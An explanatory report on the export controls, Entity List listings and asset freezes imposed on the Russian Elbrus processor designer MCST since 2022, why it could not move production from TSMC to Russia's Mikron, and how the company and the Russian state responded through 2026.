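# Sanctions and export controls on the Russian chip designer MCST since 2022

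## What is MCST, and why did it depend on foreign factories?

MCST (Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies) is a Russian company that designs computer processors. Its main product is the Elbrus family, which Russian ministries, state companies and the military buy as a domestic alternative to Intel and AMD chips. MCST owns no chip factory, so it relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its processors until TSMC stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Taiwan have since restricted what MCST, or Russia as a whole, may buy.

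MCST was vulnerable to sanctions and export controls because no plant in Russia could make any of the processors it was selling or preparing to sell when the war began. It could do much of its other work without foreign help.

### Origins and customers

The engineers behind Elbrus came from the Lebedev Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering, a Soviet institute dating from 1948. Much of their early work was military. *The Russians Are Coming* (Diefendorff, 1999), a profile of the team in the trade journal Microprocessor Report, lists a 1960s transistor computer that ran the first antimissile system around Moscow and a later ten-processor supercomputer, Elbrus-2, also used for missile defence.

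Specialists from the institute founded MCST after the Soviet Union and its state computer enterprises disappeared; WikiChip's *MCST* gives the date as 2 March 1992. The name reflects early dealings with Sun Microsystems, the American company behind the SPARC processor architecture. It is a little unclear exactly what the Russians did for Sun. Gorshenin's company slide deck, *РОССИЙСКИЙ ПРОЦЕССР «ЭЛЬБРУС»* (2021), credits MCST with the logic and physical design of Sun's first 64-bit UltraSPARC chip in 1995, whereas Diefendorff mentions only operating systems, compilers and a software library. MCST's first microprocessor under its own name, a 150 MHz SPARC design, appeared in 2001, and the first Elbrus microprocessor, at 300 MHz, in 2007.

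Every customer that Gorshenin names is a state body or a state-controlled company. The Interior Ministry used Elbrus servers for traffic-camera offences and fingerprint analysis, a state institute processed passport and visa records on them, and Russian Railways used Elbrus machines to control track points. The central bank had reached the prototype stage with a backup payment system. Defense News' *Russian microchip maker eyes Taiwan exit in response to sanctions* cites the Russian army's newspaper for a 2018 military purchase of more than 500 Elbrus workstations for over 400 million rubles. It also reports an October 2020 Defence Ministry tender worth more than 191 million rubles. State demand has continued since the break with Taiwan. According to Vedomosti's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026), the new Soyuz-5 rocket has an eight-core Elbrus processor,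 and two rockets due to launch in 2027 are to get the same one.

Cutress (2020), in *Russia's Elbrus 8CB Microarchitecture*, describes Elbrus chips for custom servers and office PCs, often ordered to the government's requirements, and thinks a buyer outside Russia would be unlikely to get one. The state also subsidized up to 70% of the processor designers' costs, according to *Russian Chip Manufacturers Sound the Alarm* (2021) by UniPro, a software firm that works with MCST. UniPro also describes a rule that, from 2022, all computing equipment in the national register of domestic hardware had to contain a Russian processor.

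In his slides, Gorshenin classes the chip as domestic because its layout belongs to MCST. A processor could therefore count as Russian even though all its silicon came from Taiwan.

### The Elbrus line in February 2022

TSMC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes, named in nanometres (nm). They move to new nodes to make transistors smaller. The Moscow Times' *Microelectronics Stands at the Crossroads* (2011) explains that smaller transistors fit more densely on the silicon, work faster and use less energy. On recent nodes the number is closer to a product name than to a measurement of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer generation.

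Four processors matter for the rest of this report. Their specifications come from Gorshenin's MCST slides and from *Создание решений на платформе Эльбрус и ОС Нейтрино*, a 2025 slide set by Трушкин (Trushkin), the company's deputy director for development. According to CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026), TSMC manufactured all four until 2022.

| Processor | Cores | Clock speed | Process node | Foundry until 2022 |
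|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-8S | 8 | 1.3 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-8SV | 8 | 1.5 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-2S3 | 2 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC |
| Elbrus-16S | 16 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC |

(English-language sources often write 8C, 8CB, 2C3 and 16C, because the Cyrillic letters for S and V look like a Latin C and B. Gorshenin gives the 8S a clock of 1.5 GHz; the table follows the later slides and an earlier MCST talk, Kim, Bychkov and colleagues (2015), in *Russian Microprocessors of the Elbrus Architecture Series for Servers and Supercomputers*, which both have 1.3.)

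The two 28 nm chips were MCST's established products. *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023) says that TSMC made almost all processors for MCST and its main Russian rival, Baikal Electronics, on 28 nm technology. When Tom's Hardware covered the newer 16 nm chip, the 16S, in *Russian Company Tapes Out 16-Core Elbrus CPU*, MCST had a first engineering sample and expected the chip to be ready for mass production by late 2021, a few months before the invasion. The 16S was important because it promised about 1.5 trillion single-precision calculations per second, compared with 0.58 trillion for the 8SV.

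### From design to delivery

Elbrus processors have their own instruction set, the list of basic commands that software can use. It is of a type that engineers call "very long instruction word". Each instruction contains several operations that the chip carries out at once, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions) works out beforehand which operations can safely run together. MCST therefore has to write compilers as well as design chips, and it also has to write translation software to run programs built for Intel and AMD machines. Because the instruction set is its own, MCST doesn't need a licence from another company for its processor cores, whereas Baikal needs one because its chips use an architecture from the British company Arm.

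The next step is circuit design. Engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised programming language, then rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the description into logic gates, place and wire the gates, and check that signals arrive on time. The result is a layout, a set of detailed drawings, one for each layer of the chip. The layout has to obey the design rules of the foundry that will make the chip, which set limits such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap that the foundry's machines can print reliably.

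Each drawing then becomes a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The foundry shines light through the masks to print the patterns, layer by layer, onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. A first round of tests finds the faulty copies. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and mounts each good chip in a case with electrical contacts. A second round of tests checks the finished part before it goes to a computer maker.

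MCST designed its processors itself, up to the finished layout. According to Trushkin's slides, it handled the architecture and the logical and physical design, and also developed the compilers, the operating system and reference designs for motherboards. The slides list a staff of 450, with 340 in research and development. MCST bought the wafers from TSMC, and the masks would work only with the TSMC process they were drawn for. It is not clear from the slides who packaged and tested the chips.

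They also do not name a supplier of EDA software. Diefendorff found in 1999 that the Elbrus team could not afford the tools to simulate its new processor at the transistor level. The team wrote many of its own tools and checked the timing of critical circuits by hand with HSPICE, a commercial simulator. But the 16S has about 12 billion transistors, and foundries prepare their design rules for use with the leading commercial EDA programs. It would be surprising if MCST had designed a 16 nm chip using only its own tools.

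One of the designs, the 2S3, also included foreign technology. Gorshenin presents Elbrus as independent of licensed foreign circuit blocks, but the same slides list a PowerVR graphics unit and video circuits from the British firm Imagination, plus more video circuits from Google. His claim seems fair for the processor cores but wrong for the 2S3 as a whole.

The 2015 talk by Kim and colleagues suggests that MCST relied on Taiwan for more than its most advanced chips. TSMC made the older Elbrus-4S at 65 nm and the Elbrus-2S+ at 90 nm. It also made a companion chip, which links the processor to disks, network and USB ports, on a 130 nm process that was already old when production began in 2011.

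### Why Mikron could not take over

Russia's most advanced chip factory, Mikron in Zelenograd near Moscow, can produce chips at roughly 90 nm at best. Mikron licensed that process from the French-Italian manufacturer STMicroelectronics in 2010 and had the equipment more or less ready by the end of 2012, according to ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015). *Mikron 1663RU1* attributes the slow start to tiny production volumes and scarce money. The first 90 nm product to reach commercial customers was a memory chip. The wider industry had reached 90 nm in 2002, according to The Moscow Times, about a decade before Mikron.

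Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reports that Mikron made a further agreement with STMicroelectronics in 2011 to produce 65 nm chips, but the cooperation stopped in 2014 after the sanctions over Crimea. A decade later, Mikron was still working at 180 to 90 nm, making chips for transport cards, internet equipment and a narrow range of other uses. More advanced equipment is hard to buy because almost all advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto chips, come from the Dutch company ASML, with a small share from Nikon and Canon, as The Insider notes. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, admitted in December 2022 that the country had no facilities to produce processors like MCST's, according to Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022).

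MCST could not send its existing layouts to Mikron and accept a slower chip, because a layout fits one process at one foundry. Its wires and gaps are too fine for 90 nm equipment to print, and enlarging everything in proportion would not work. The ready-made parts from which engineers assemble a layout (logic gates, memory cells, the circuits that connect to external memory) have electrical properties specific to the process, so at another plant the signals would arrive at different times and the chip would fail its timing checks. The 16 nm designs would be even harder to move, since TSMC's 16 nm transistors have a raised, fin-like shape that a 90 nm line cannot build. The instruction set, the software and much of the logical description could be reused, but the physical design, the masks and the testing would have to be redone. Urusov judges that moving a chip from TSMC to any other producer,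 even another modern foundry, is only marginally easier than developing a new one.

MCST's newer processors would also be too large to make at 90 nm, according to a rough calculation from the transistor counts and chip areas in the reference page *MCST Elbrus (МЦСТ Эльбрус)*. MCST's 90 nm processors held between 1.3 and 1.5 million transistors per square millimetre, while the 28 nm Elbrus-8S held about 8.5 million. At the older density, the 8S, with its 2.7 billion transistors, would grow from 321 square millimetres to about 1,800 to 2,100. A standard lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. The 16S would need at least 7,800 square millimetres, or a quarter of a 200 mm wafer. Density varies with the mix of memory and logic, so these figures could be off by a fair margin without changing the conclusion.

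Mikron could make only a much less powerful Elbrus, as it had done before. Its Elbrus-2SM of 2014 was a dual-core 90 nm processor that ran at 300 MHz, while TSMC's 90 nm version of the same design, the 2S+, reached 500 MHz. When MCST raised the idea of moving production to Zelenograd in 2022, it was considering a return to roughly that level. A Russian analyst told Defense News that he thought Mikron could supply the defence sector on its own, though with lower quality. That may be right for embedded military electronics, which often need only a modest chip, but such chips would be of little use to a ministry running a data centre.

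### Supply problems before the invasion

According to Defense News, the Interior Ministry complained about the production capacity of Elbrus processors in January 2022, before any foundry had turned MCST away, and MCST replied that it was looking into the problem. The report gives no figures or cause. A queue at TSMC is a plausible explanation, because a company without a factory receives only the wafers it has booked, and there was a worldwide chip shortage in 2021. Small orders or a lack of money could also have limited production.

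In June 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Trade proposed waiting until 2023 to require Russian processors in registered hardware, and dropping the requirement to assemble system boards in Russia. MCST, Baikal and two other designers objected, and UniPro, which shared their interest, warned of a severe blow to sales. The dispute continued into January 2022, when MCST's chief executive, Alexander Kim, wrote to officials opposing a relaxation of the rules that would have allowed foreign-made motherboards. MCST was thus urging the state to hold buyers to Russian chips in the same month that one of its customers doubted enough would arrive. Because supply was already in doubt before February 2022, a later shortage of Elbrus machines is by itself weak evidence of what the sanctions did.

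### Export controls and asset freezes

The measures that followed the invasion are export controls and asset freezes. An export control forbids suppliers to send certain goods, software or technology to a given country or buyer without a licence, but it does not freeze the buyer's bank accounts. An asset freeze forbids people and companies under the freezing state's jurisdiction to deal with the targeted party's property or provide it with funds or economic resources. DFNC's *New Challenges for Russian CPUs* describes the British measures against MCST as also covering technological services, loans and contributions to the company's capital.

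## Which measures hit MCST, and how do they reach chips made in Taiwan?

A US export rule of 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, did the most to cut off MCST's chips, though it does not name the company. The rule covers many goods that factories outside the United States make with American software or machinery for Russian customers. TSMC stopped supplying Russia within days. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also listed MCST by name in 2022. Taiwan has listed the company too, but the date is unclear.

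### The US Entity List

The United States controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's export office administers. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology in or from the United States, wherever they are now, and to some foreign-made goods. These are all "items subject to the EAR". A supplier needs a licence for such an item only if a rule requires one for that item, destination or customer. The Entity List, a rule about customers, names companies and people to whom no supplier, American or foreign, may send the specified items without a licence.

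The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022) added MCST to the Entity List with effect from 3 March 2022. The 91 additions also included its rival Baikal Electronics and many shipyards and weapons designers. The company is listed as "MCST Lebedev", apparently after Sergei Lebedev, the Soviet computer pioneer for whom the founders' old institute is named. The entry includes three aliases (Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies, AO MTSST and ZAO Elbrus-MCST) and two Moscow addresses.

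The bureau gave no separate reason for listing MCST. It said all 91 listed entities had "been involved in, contributed to, or otherwise supported" Russia's security services, its military and defence sectors, or military research. That fits the army's purchases of Elbrus workstations, but the listing is not evidence of any particular deal.

Suppliers now need a licence to send MCST any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. The bureau reviews applications under a policy of denial, and no licence exceptions apply. The committee of US departments that decides who is on the list can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

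The only concession covered goods already on board a carrier on 3 March under an actual order. These could continue under whatever permission they had before that date. This would have helped little with a wafer from TSMC, because the February rule had already imposed a separate licence requirement.

### The two foreign direct product rules

An Elbrus wafer has little American content, since the layout comes from Moscow and the silicon from Taiwan. The EAR usually cover a foreign-made product only if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. A foreign direct product rule applies based on how the factory made the product, regardless of its content. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created two such rules on 24 February 2022, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military end users marked with a "footnote 3" on the Entity List.

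Both rules depend on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into categories numbered 0 to 9. Electronics are in category 3 and computers in category 4. Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed there are classified as EAR99, which includes most everyday goods.

| Condition | Russia-wide rule | Military end-user rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software or technology behind the product | US-origin, from categories 3 to 9 | Subject to the EAR, from any category |
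| *Or* the plant, or a major component of it | Itself a direct product of US-origin software or technology from categories 3 to 9 | The same, but from any category |
| EAR99 products | Not covered | Covered |
| What the supplier knows | The product is going to Russia, or will go into (or help to make or develop) a non-EAR99 part, component or equipment made in or bound for Russia | The product will go into (or help to make or develop) something that a footnote 3 entity makes, buys or orders |
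| Licence exceptions | A few | None, unless the entity's own entry allows one |
| Review of applications | Denial, with some case-by-case grounds | Denial |

The product has to meet one of the first two conditions, plus the condition about the supplier's knowledge. If TSMC had finished an Elbrus-16S wafer for MCST in March 2022, using American machines and design software, the Russia-wide rule would have applied as follows.

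1. **The product must not be EAR99.** The control list has an entry for ordinary processors, numbered 3A991, and a clock speed above 25 MHz is enough to fall under it. The 16S runs at 2 GHz.
2. **American software, technology or machinery must be behind it.** The design software might be enough, but there is room for argument. MCST's EDA supplier is unknown, and a lawyer could say that the software's direct product is the layout and not the silicon. The machinery is a much safer basis. TSMC's production lines use deposition, etching and inspection machines from US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and one essential machine that embodies listed US technology is sufficient.
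3. **TSMC must know that the wafer is bound for Russia.** Its customer is a Moscow company, so it does. Sending the wafer to a packaging plant in another Asian country first would not help, because the licence requirement covers a shipment to any destination if the supplier knows that the product will end up in Russia.
4. **The exporting country must not be exempt.** Taiwan was not exempt in March 2022.

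TSMC would therefore have needed a US licence, which it would almost certainly not have got. The grounds for case-by-case review include flight safety, humanitarian needs and telecoms work by Western companies, and a server processor for Russian ministries seems unlikely to fit any of them.

### Why footnote 3 did not apply

The military end-user rule is stricter, but it does not seem to be the one that applied to MCST. Its key condition is that the buyer's Entity List entry carries footnote 3, which goes with section 744.21 of the EAR, on military end users. MCST's entry of March 2022 has no footnote 3 and cites only section 744.11, the general provision on parties that act against US security or foreign policy interests.

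The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2022) shows that the difference was deliberate. That rule, of 1 April, added 120 Russian and Belarusian entities. It listed 95 of them under both sections and gave them footnote 3, and it listed the other 25 under section 744.11 alone, without the footnote. Two months later, a rule in the Federal Register (2022) counted 146 footnote 3 entities and named the three rules that had added them. The rule that listed MCST is not one of the three. So as of June 2022, the bureau had publicly tied MCST to the Russian military but had not classed it as a military end user.

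A later amendment could have added the mark, but that would change little for processors, which the Russia-wide rule already covers. The stricter military end-user rule could also apply to an Elbrus chip indirectly. The Federal Security Service (FSB) is a footnote 3 entity, so if TSMC knew that a wafer's chips would go into servers the FSB had ordered, the military end-user rule would cover the wafer regardless of MCST's own status.

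In practice, the Russia-wide rule was the one that applied to MCST's wafers, and it took effect a week before MCST was listed. The listing extended the controls to EAR99 items, removed the remaining licence exceptions, and served as a warning to any supplier who checks customers' names.

### The exemption for partner countries

The United States does not apply the two foreign direct product rules to exports from countries that have committed to similar controls. The first exempt countries were the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. By April 2022 the bureau had added South Korea, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Exporters in these countries follow their own country's law on Russia, although some exemptions may be partial.

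Taiwan was in neither group, so TSMC had to comply with the US rules directly. Taiwan seems to have joined the exempt countries in early 2023, after adopting its own controls. This probably made no practical difference to MCST, since Taiwanese law already restricted the same chips. The exemption also lifts only the licence requirements of the two foreign direct product rules. On a plain reading, a wafer that meets the conditions of those rules is still subject to the EAR, and still needs a licence because MCST is on the Entity List.

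The exemption matters more for chipmaking machines. The main makers of lithography machines are Dutch and Japanese, so it is mainly EU and Japanese law that stops them from equipping a Russian plant such as Mikron. American machines are subject to the EAR without any special rule.

### Design software

Most EDA software is also subject to the EAR without any foreign direct product rule, because the two largest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Since 24 February 2022 a supplier has needed a licence to send Russia any software in categories 3 to 9. MCST's listing extended the licence requirement, for MCST, to all software subject to the EAR.

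These controls work slowly. EDA suppliers usually sell fixed-term licences, so a customer that loses access to renewals, updates and support falls behind over some years. The controls can't remove copies already in Moscow. Moving to a new foundry process is a bigger problem, because it requires current design rules and software that can read them.

In 2024 the United States tightened the rules for everyone in Russia. An August 2024 rule, published on the US government's GovInfo site, requires a licence even for EAR99 computer-aided design software and its updates, though it does not specifically mention electronic design automation (EDA). From 12 September 2024, the US Treasury also banned providing IT support and cloud services for design and manufacturing software to anyone in Russia. MCST already could not legally buy these products and services in its own name, so the main effect on it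 was probably to make buying them through other Russian companies harder.

### The US asset freeze

The United States froze MCST's assets on 15 September 2022. According to a Department of State notice (2025), the legal ground was that MCST operates in Russia's technology sector, which is enough for sanctions under Executive Order 14024. The order also generally forbids Americans to do business with the company. The department took the same step against Baikal that day.

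It also blocked two computer institutes that appear to be close to MCST, the Bruk institute (INEUM) on 2 August and the Kartsev institute on 15 September. Base's *JSC Moscow Center of Sparc Technologies*, a web page that combines sanctions lists from many countries, includes both institutes' street addresses among MCST's. This could reflect shared premises or ownership.

An asset freeze does not by itself forbid a Taiwanese or Chinese foundry to make chips for MCST, but it can interfere with payment to the foundry, and this effect has grown over time. In 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include companies blocked under Executive Order 14024, and warned that foreign banks risk sanctions if they handle transactions involving that base. A bank outside the United States now runs that risk if it processes a significant payment from MCST.

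### The British freeze and the Arm misunderstanding

The United Kingdom froze MCST's assets on 4 May 2022. British suppliers must withhold "economic resources" from the company, and these include intangible assets, so a valuable technology licence can count.

Elbrus does not use Arm's instruction set, so MCST had little need for Arm's processor designs. Many news reports at the time nonetheless concluded that the freeze had cut off both MCST and Baikal from those designs, which was a serious loss only for Baikal. MCST may have used some of the ready-made circuit libraries that Arm also sells for foundry processes, but the reports were about the processor architecture.

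MCST clearly depended on one British supplier, Imagination, whose graphics and video circuits are in the Elbrus-2S3. The freeze prevents Imagination from selling MCST newer versions or supporting the old ones, so a successor to the 2S3 would need graphics from somewhere else. The server processors, including the 16S, are much less exposed.

### The EU listing

The EU restricts MCST through export controls under Regulation 833/2014, which bans the sale of dual-use goods and advanced technology, including many chips and chipmaking machines, to anyone in Russia. National authorities can authorise some exceptions, but these are much narrower for organisations listed in Annex IV. Better Regulation's *Annex I* (2022) reproduces the opening of the list as it stood in December 2022 and links it to Articles 2(7), 2a(7) and 2b(1). For listed organisations, Article 2b(1) allows few exceptions beyond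 emergencies that threaten health, safety or the environment, and some contracts from before the invasion.

MCST probably entered Annex IV on 15 March 2022, when the EU added a block of names that closely follows the US list of 3 March. *JSC MOSCOW CENTER OF SPARC TECHNOLOGIES*, an entry in the public database OpenSanctions, is consistent with an Annex IV listing because it cites the EU's Official Journal and sanctions map but not the consolidated list of EU asset freezes. A newer version of the list, from the Council of the EU (2025), gives tax numbers, addresses and listing dates, which should make it harder for a company to avoid detection by spelling its name differently.

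The listing mattered less for MCST than it would for a company with a factory, since MCST's wafers did not come from the EU. But it made European suppliers even less likely to get permission to sell software, test equipment or components to MCST.

### Taiwan's own controls

TSMC halted sales to Russia in late February 2022 and said it would comply with the new export rules. Taiwan's detailed limits on chip exports to Russia and Belarus came in June, more than three months later. TSMC was therefore responding to US law, and perhaps also protecting its reputation. The decision was commercially easy because Russian orders were tiny by TSMC's standards and the company could not run its plants without American machines.

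The June limits are very low. A chip needs an export permit if it exceeds any of several thresholds, including a clock speed of 25 MHz, 144 pins and an arithmetic unit of 32 bits. These thresholds closely match the US control-list entries for ordinary chips, so Taiwan seems to have borrowed them.

The Elbrus-16S exceeds all three limits. Its 2 GHz clock speed is 80 times the limit, its arithmetic units work on 64-bit numbers, and its memory connections alone require far more than 144 pins. The older Elbrus-8S, at 1.3 GHz, runs at 52 times the clock limit. Even the 150 MHz chip that MCST introduced in 2001 would be at six times the limit, so MCST could not have avoided the restrictions by ordering an older or slower design.

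Taiwan also appears to list MCST by name. Base includes the code "tw_shtc", which refers to Taiwan's list of restricted parties for strategic high-tech commodities. The older OpenSanctions page does not mention a Taiwanese list. The listing may be fairly recent, or the database may have started collecting the Taiwanese list later. A listing by name would matter mostly for indirect orders, where a Taiwanese exporter ships to a third country but learns that MCST is the real customer.

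Base still showed MCST on the US, British, EU and Taiwanese lists in 2026, as well as those of Switzerland, Japan, Canada and Ukraine.

| Measure | Date | Target | Effect on MCST, and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Russia-wide foreign direct product rule | 24 February 2022 | Russia | Wafers made with US machinery or software need a licence, normally refused. Taiwan seems to have become exempt in early 2023 |
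| TSMC's halt | Late February 2022 | Russian customers | Ended MCST's wafer supply from Taiwan |
| US Entity List | 3 March 2022 | MCST | Licence needed for every item subject to the EAR, under a policy of denial. No footnote 3 as of June 2022 |
| EU Regulation 833/2014, Annex IV | Probably 15 March 2022 | MCST | Very few exceptions to the EU's ban on dual-use and advanced technology |
| UK asset freeze | 4 May 2022 | MCST | No funds or economic resources from British suppliers, including Imagination |
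| Taiwan's chip export limits | June 2022 | Russia and Belarus | Every current Elbrus processor is far above the limits |
| US asset freeze | 15 September 2022 | MCST | No business with Americans. Since 2024, foreign banks also risk sanctions |
| US software and IT service restrictions | 2024 | Russia | Design software and support harder to obtain through other Russian companies |
| Taiwanese listing by name | Unclear; in place by 2026 | MCST | Probably makes indirect orders from Taiwan harder |

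## How did MCST and the Russian government respond?

MCST first looked into moving production to Mikron, then hoped to use a future Russian 28 nm plant. There is no sign that either plan has produced an Elbrus processor, and the deliveries CNews reported in June 2026 came from a factory abroad. The government confirmed in 2024 that another chip designer was managing MCST. In 2026 it began combining Russia's chip factories into one company with a very large budget, but MCST does not appear to be part of that company.

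### The Mikron talks of 2022

Russia put Taiwan on its list of unfriendly countries in March 2022. The deputy trade minister, Vasily Shpak, called a possible departure from Taiwan "not a tragedy", according to Defense News. Chip companies seemed more worried, and several asked the government that month to add them to its list of "backbone enterprises", which would have let them set up facilities in China with state support. Defense News does not name the companies or report a decision. Ruslan Pukhov, who heads a Moscow defence think tank, doubted that relying on China would be much better and recommended tax relief for Russian manufacturers.

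MCST looked for a solution in Russia. In April Konstantin Trushkin, then its deputy head for marketing, said that Mikron could make 90 nm processors, according to ICT.Moscow's *Elbrus Processor Developer to Transfer Production from Taiwan to Russia* (2022). MCST was also considering a separate Elbrus business with no connection to itself, though ICT.Moscow gives no reason. A company that was not itself sanctioned might have found it easier to deal with foreign suppliers and banks, but the US Russia-wide rule would still have covered its chips.

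By 30 May MCST was in talks with Mikron. According to Interfax's *Elbrus processors developer preparing to transfer production to Zelenograd's Mikron from Taiwan* (2022), Trushkin told the newspaper RBC that sanctions had closed off foreign factories and that Russian plants could make "decent processors" for critical infrastructure, information security and other markets. He doesn't seem to have quantified the loss of performance.

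An unnamed source in the IT market was more pessimistic, telling RBC that the move would take at least a year and cost several billion roubles. The source thought the resulting chips would at best suit cash registers, some custom uses and "thin clients" (simple terminals that load their operating system from a server). Given the limits of Mikron's 90 nm process, the source's view is more convincing than Trushkin's.

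Only talks are publicly known to have taken place. The source estimated that the first chips could appear from mid-2023, but Trushkin's 2025 slides show no 90 nm processor in MCST's range. A chip made only for the military might not appear in a public presentation, so a small defence project remains possible.

Mikron's own supplies were also uncertain. The state defence conglomerate Rostec, which shared control of Mikron, announced at the start of 2023 that it was preparing to make 150 mm and 200 mm silicon wafers. In July the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said it was still unclear when production would start.

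### Elvis takes over the management

In October 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Trade confirmed to Vedomosti that Elvis, a Zelenograd chip designer, had taken over management of MCST. The ministry said it wanted to stabilise MCST and preserve the Elbrus architecture after the company failed to fulfil a state defence order, according to the Russian news site www1.ru.

The ministry did not say what MCST had failed to deliver, so the failure is weak evidence of the sanctions' effects. If the order was for finished processors or computers, the loss of TSMC as a manufacturer is the obvious explanation. If it was for a new design, the cause could just as well have been a shortage of money or engineers.

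Elvis received powers to run MCST but no shares in it. This gave MCST no way around US controls, because the March 2022 rule that added MCST to the Entity List appears to have added Elvis too.

Elvis has had trouble with its own state contracts. www1.ru (2025) reported that the ministry fined it 49.1 million roubles for delivering the preliminary design of an avionics processor for combat systems 78 days late. Elvis had signed the contract, worth 1.1 billion roubles, in December 2024, two months after the ministry confirmed its role at MCST. In June 2026 CNews reported another fine, over a module for identifying and controlling drones. The ministry had expected Elvis to complete MCST's defence work promptly, though a 78-day delay is not long in chip development.

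It is unclear whether Elvis still manages MCST. Dmitry Bulkin replaced Anton Semiletov as director of Elvis on 27 July 2026. Semiletov had run the company since December 2020. CNews found the change in the state company register and reported it in August. Nobody seems to have announced since then that the arrangement with MCST has ended.

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, may have acquired a role in MCST, Elvis or both, but the evidence is thin. The CNews company directory lists MCST under Rosatom and a unit called NPO KIS. The Russian initials KIS can stand for "critical information systems", and Bulkin also heads a firm called TD Critical Information Systems.

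### Waiting for a 28 nm plant

MCST's later public statements were about a plant that had not yet been built. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*, Trushkin told an event in Moscow, probably in 2025, "We hope that such fabs will emerge between 2028 and 2030." A Russian 28 nm plant could make chips similar to the Elbrus-8S and 8SV, but they would need a new physical design.

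Trushkin also argued that no one would license Russian plants to make processors with Intel's instruction set, so the plants would make chips with other instruction sets, such as Elbrus. He expected MCST to be the first to deliver a high-performance processor from a Russian plant.

Tom's Hardware notes that Russia had set the same 2030 target several years earlier. When Trushkin spoke, Russian engineers had developed a lithography machine for 350 nm chips, but no one had begun mass production with it. A 130 nm machine was still in development.

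Another speaker at the event, Dmitry Gusev of the security company InfoTeKS, doubted that a factory would be enough. His company had tried to build Elbrus processors into its products six or seven years earlier but gave up because it could not find people to adapt the software. He wanted the state to fund university training first, so companies would have enough specialists in five to eight years. He also opposed forcing customers to adopt the chips.

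MCST was already doing some of this. According to Trushkin's slides, it had a department at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, an agreement with another technical university and 40 students on its staff. The company had published the source code of its Linux kernel and about 700 software packages, and it offered outside developers remote access to Elbrus servers.

The slides contain much less about future chips. MCST's newest processors date from 2022, and the presentation doesn't mention a successor, foundry or production date. Even some of the performance figures for the Elbrus-2S3 seem to be calculated rather than measured. One comparison, marked "forecast", gives it exactly half the response times of the older Elbrus-1S+, which runs at half the clock speed. Samples may have been scarce, or the test software may simply not have been ready.

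Rostec said it had finalised the MP21, a 95 mm square single-board computer built around the 2S3, but refused to tell CNews when production would start, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmaker unveils Raspberry Pi competitor despite US sanction woes*. The MP21 also appears in Trushkin's slides. Finishing the design was an achievement, but Rostec could not have sold many boards without a supply of processors.

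### Lithography and state funding in 2026

In February 2026 the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, announced that Russia had rejoined the countries that make chipmaking equipment. According to www1.ru (2026), he said there were only three such countries, which is doubtful because the Netherlands, Japan and the United States already make three without Russia. He added that Russia would master production of 130 nm lithography machines during the year.

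Even if industry delivers the promised 130 nm machine, it would do little for MCST. Mikron already runs a process one generation ahead of that on imported equipment. Of the parts that TSMC used to make for MCST, the machine would suit only the old companion chip. It would still help Russia replace foreign machines that are hard to repair under sanctions.

In July, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service published a much bleaker account, *russia Has Officially Admitted the Failure of Its "Electronic Sovereignty" Initiative* (2026). The service claims that Russia, at its industry ministry's initiative, has cut its 2030 target for the share of domestic electronics in government projects from 80% to 58.7%. It also claims that spending on the relevant state programme fell from $338.4 million in 2024 to $62.6 million in 2026, and that the government pushed production deadlines for processors and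 modems back to 2032.

The service works for a country at war with Russia, and it names no Russian document that readers could check the figures against. The reported delay is plausible, because Russian plans leaked since then have even later dates for advanced chips. The service's explanation, that Russia has "run out of money", is less consistent with planned spending. At recent exchange rates $62.6 million is roughly 5 billion roubles, whereas the draft plan for the new combined chip company provides 142 billion for 2026 alone, of which only 10 billion is to come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The explanation and the draft plan could both be accurate if the government is cutting older programmes and putting its money into the new company.

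### The combined microelectronics company

Manturov announced the company, known by its Russian initials OMK, on 28 September 2026. Its base is Integral Systems, a Sberbank company, and it will receive the proceeds of a new levy on electronics that starts on 1 December, according to Vesti.ru's *РФ сформирует объединенную микроэлектронную компанию* (2026). Manturov said he had originally opposed a combined company, but that separate firms could not manage investment on the scale required. He also promised that OMK would not absorb successful private chip companies.

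MCST does not seem to belong to OMK. In December, CNews listed two groups as already being members: Element, which owns Mikron, and NM-Tech, which is building a plant in Zelenograd for 300 mm wafers. The chipmaker Angstrem is to join later. An earlier CNews report also lists a test laboratory and a photomask centre as possible members. CNews mentions Elvis only as the owner of Elko, a circuit-board assembly plant that OMK may buy in 2027. The membership could still change, because the strategy is a draft that Sberbank sent to the government for approval in September.

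CNews reported that the draft provides for 1.101 trillion roubles of investment by 2036. Of this, 1.031 trillion is for production and only 50 billion, less than 5%, is for developing and designing chips, which is what MCST does. In 2020 Rostec had said that it could modernise the industry for 800 billion, while others in the industry expected more than a trillion. The draft's total is closer to the higher estimate, though prices have risen since 2020.

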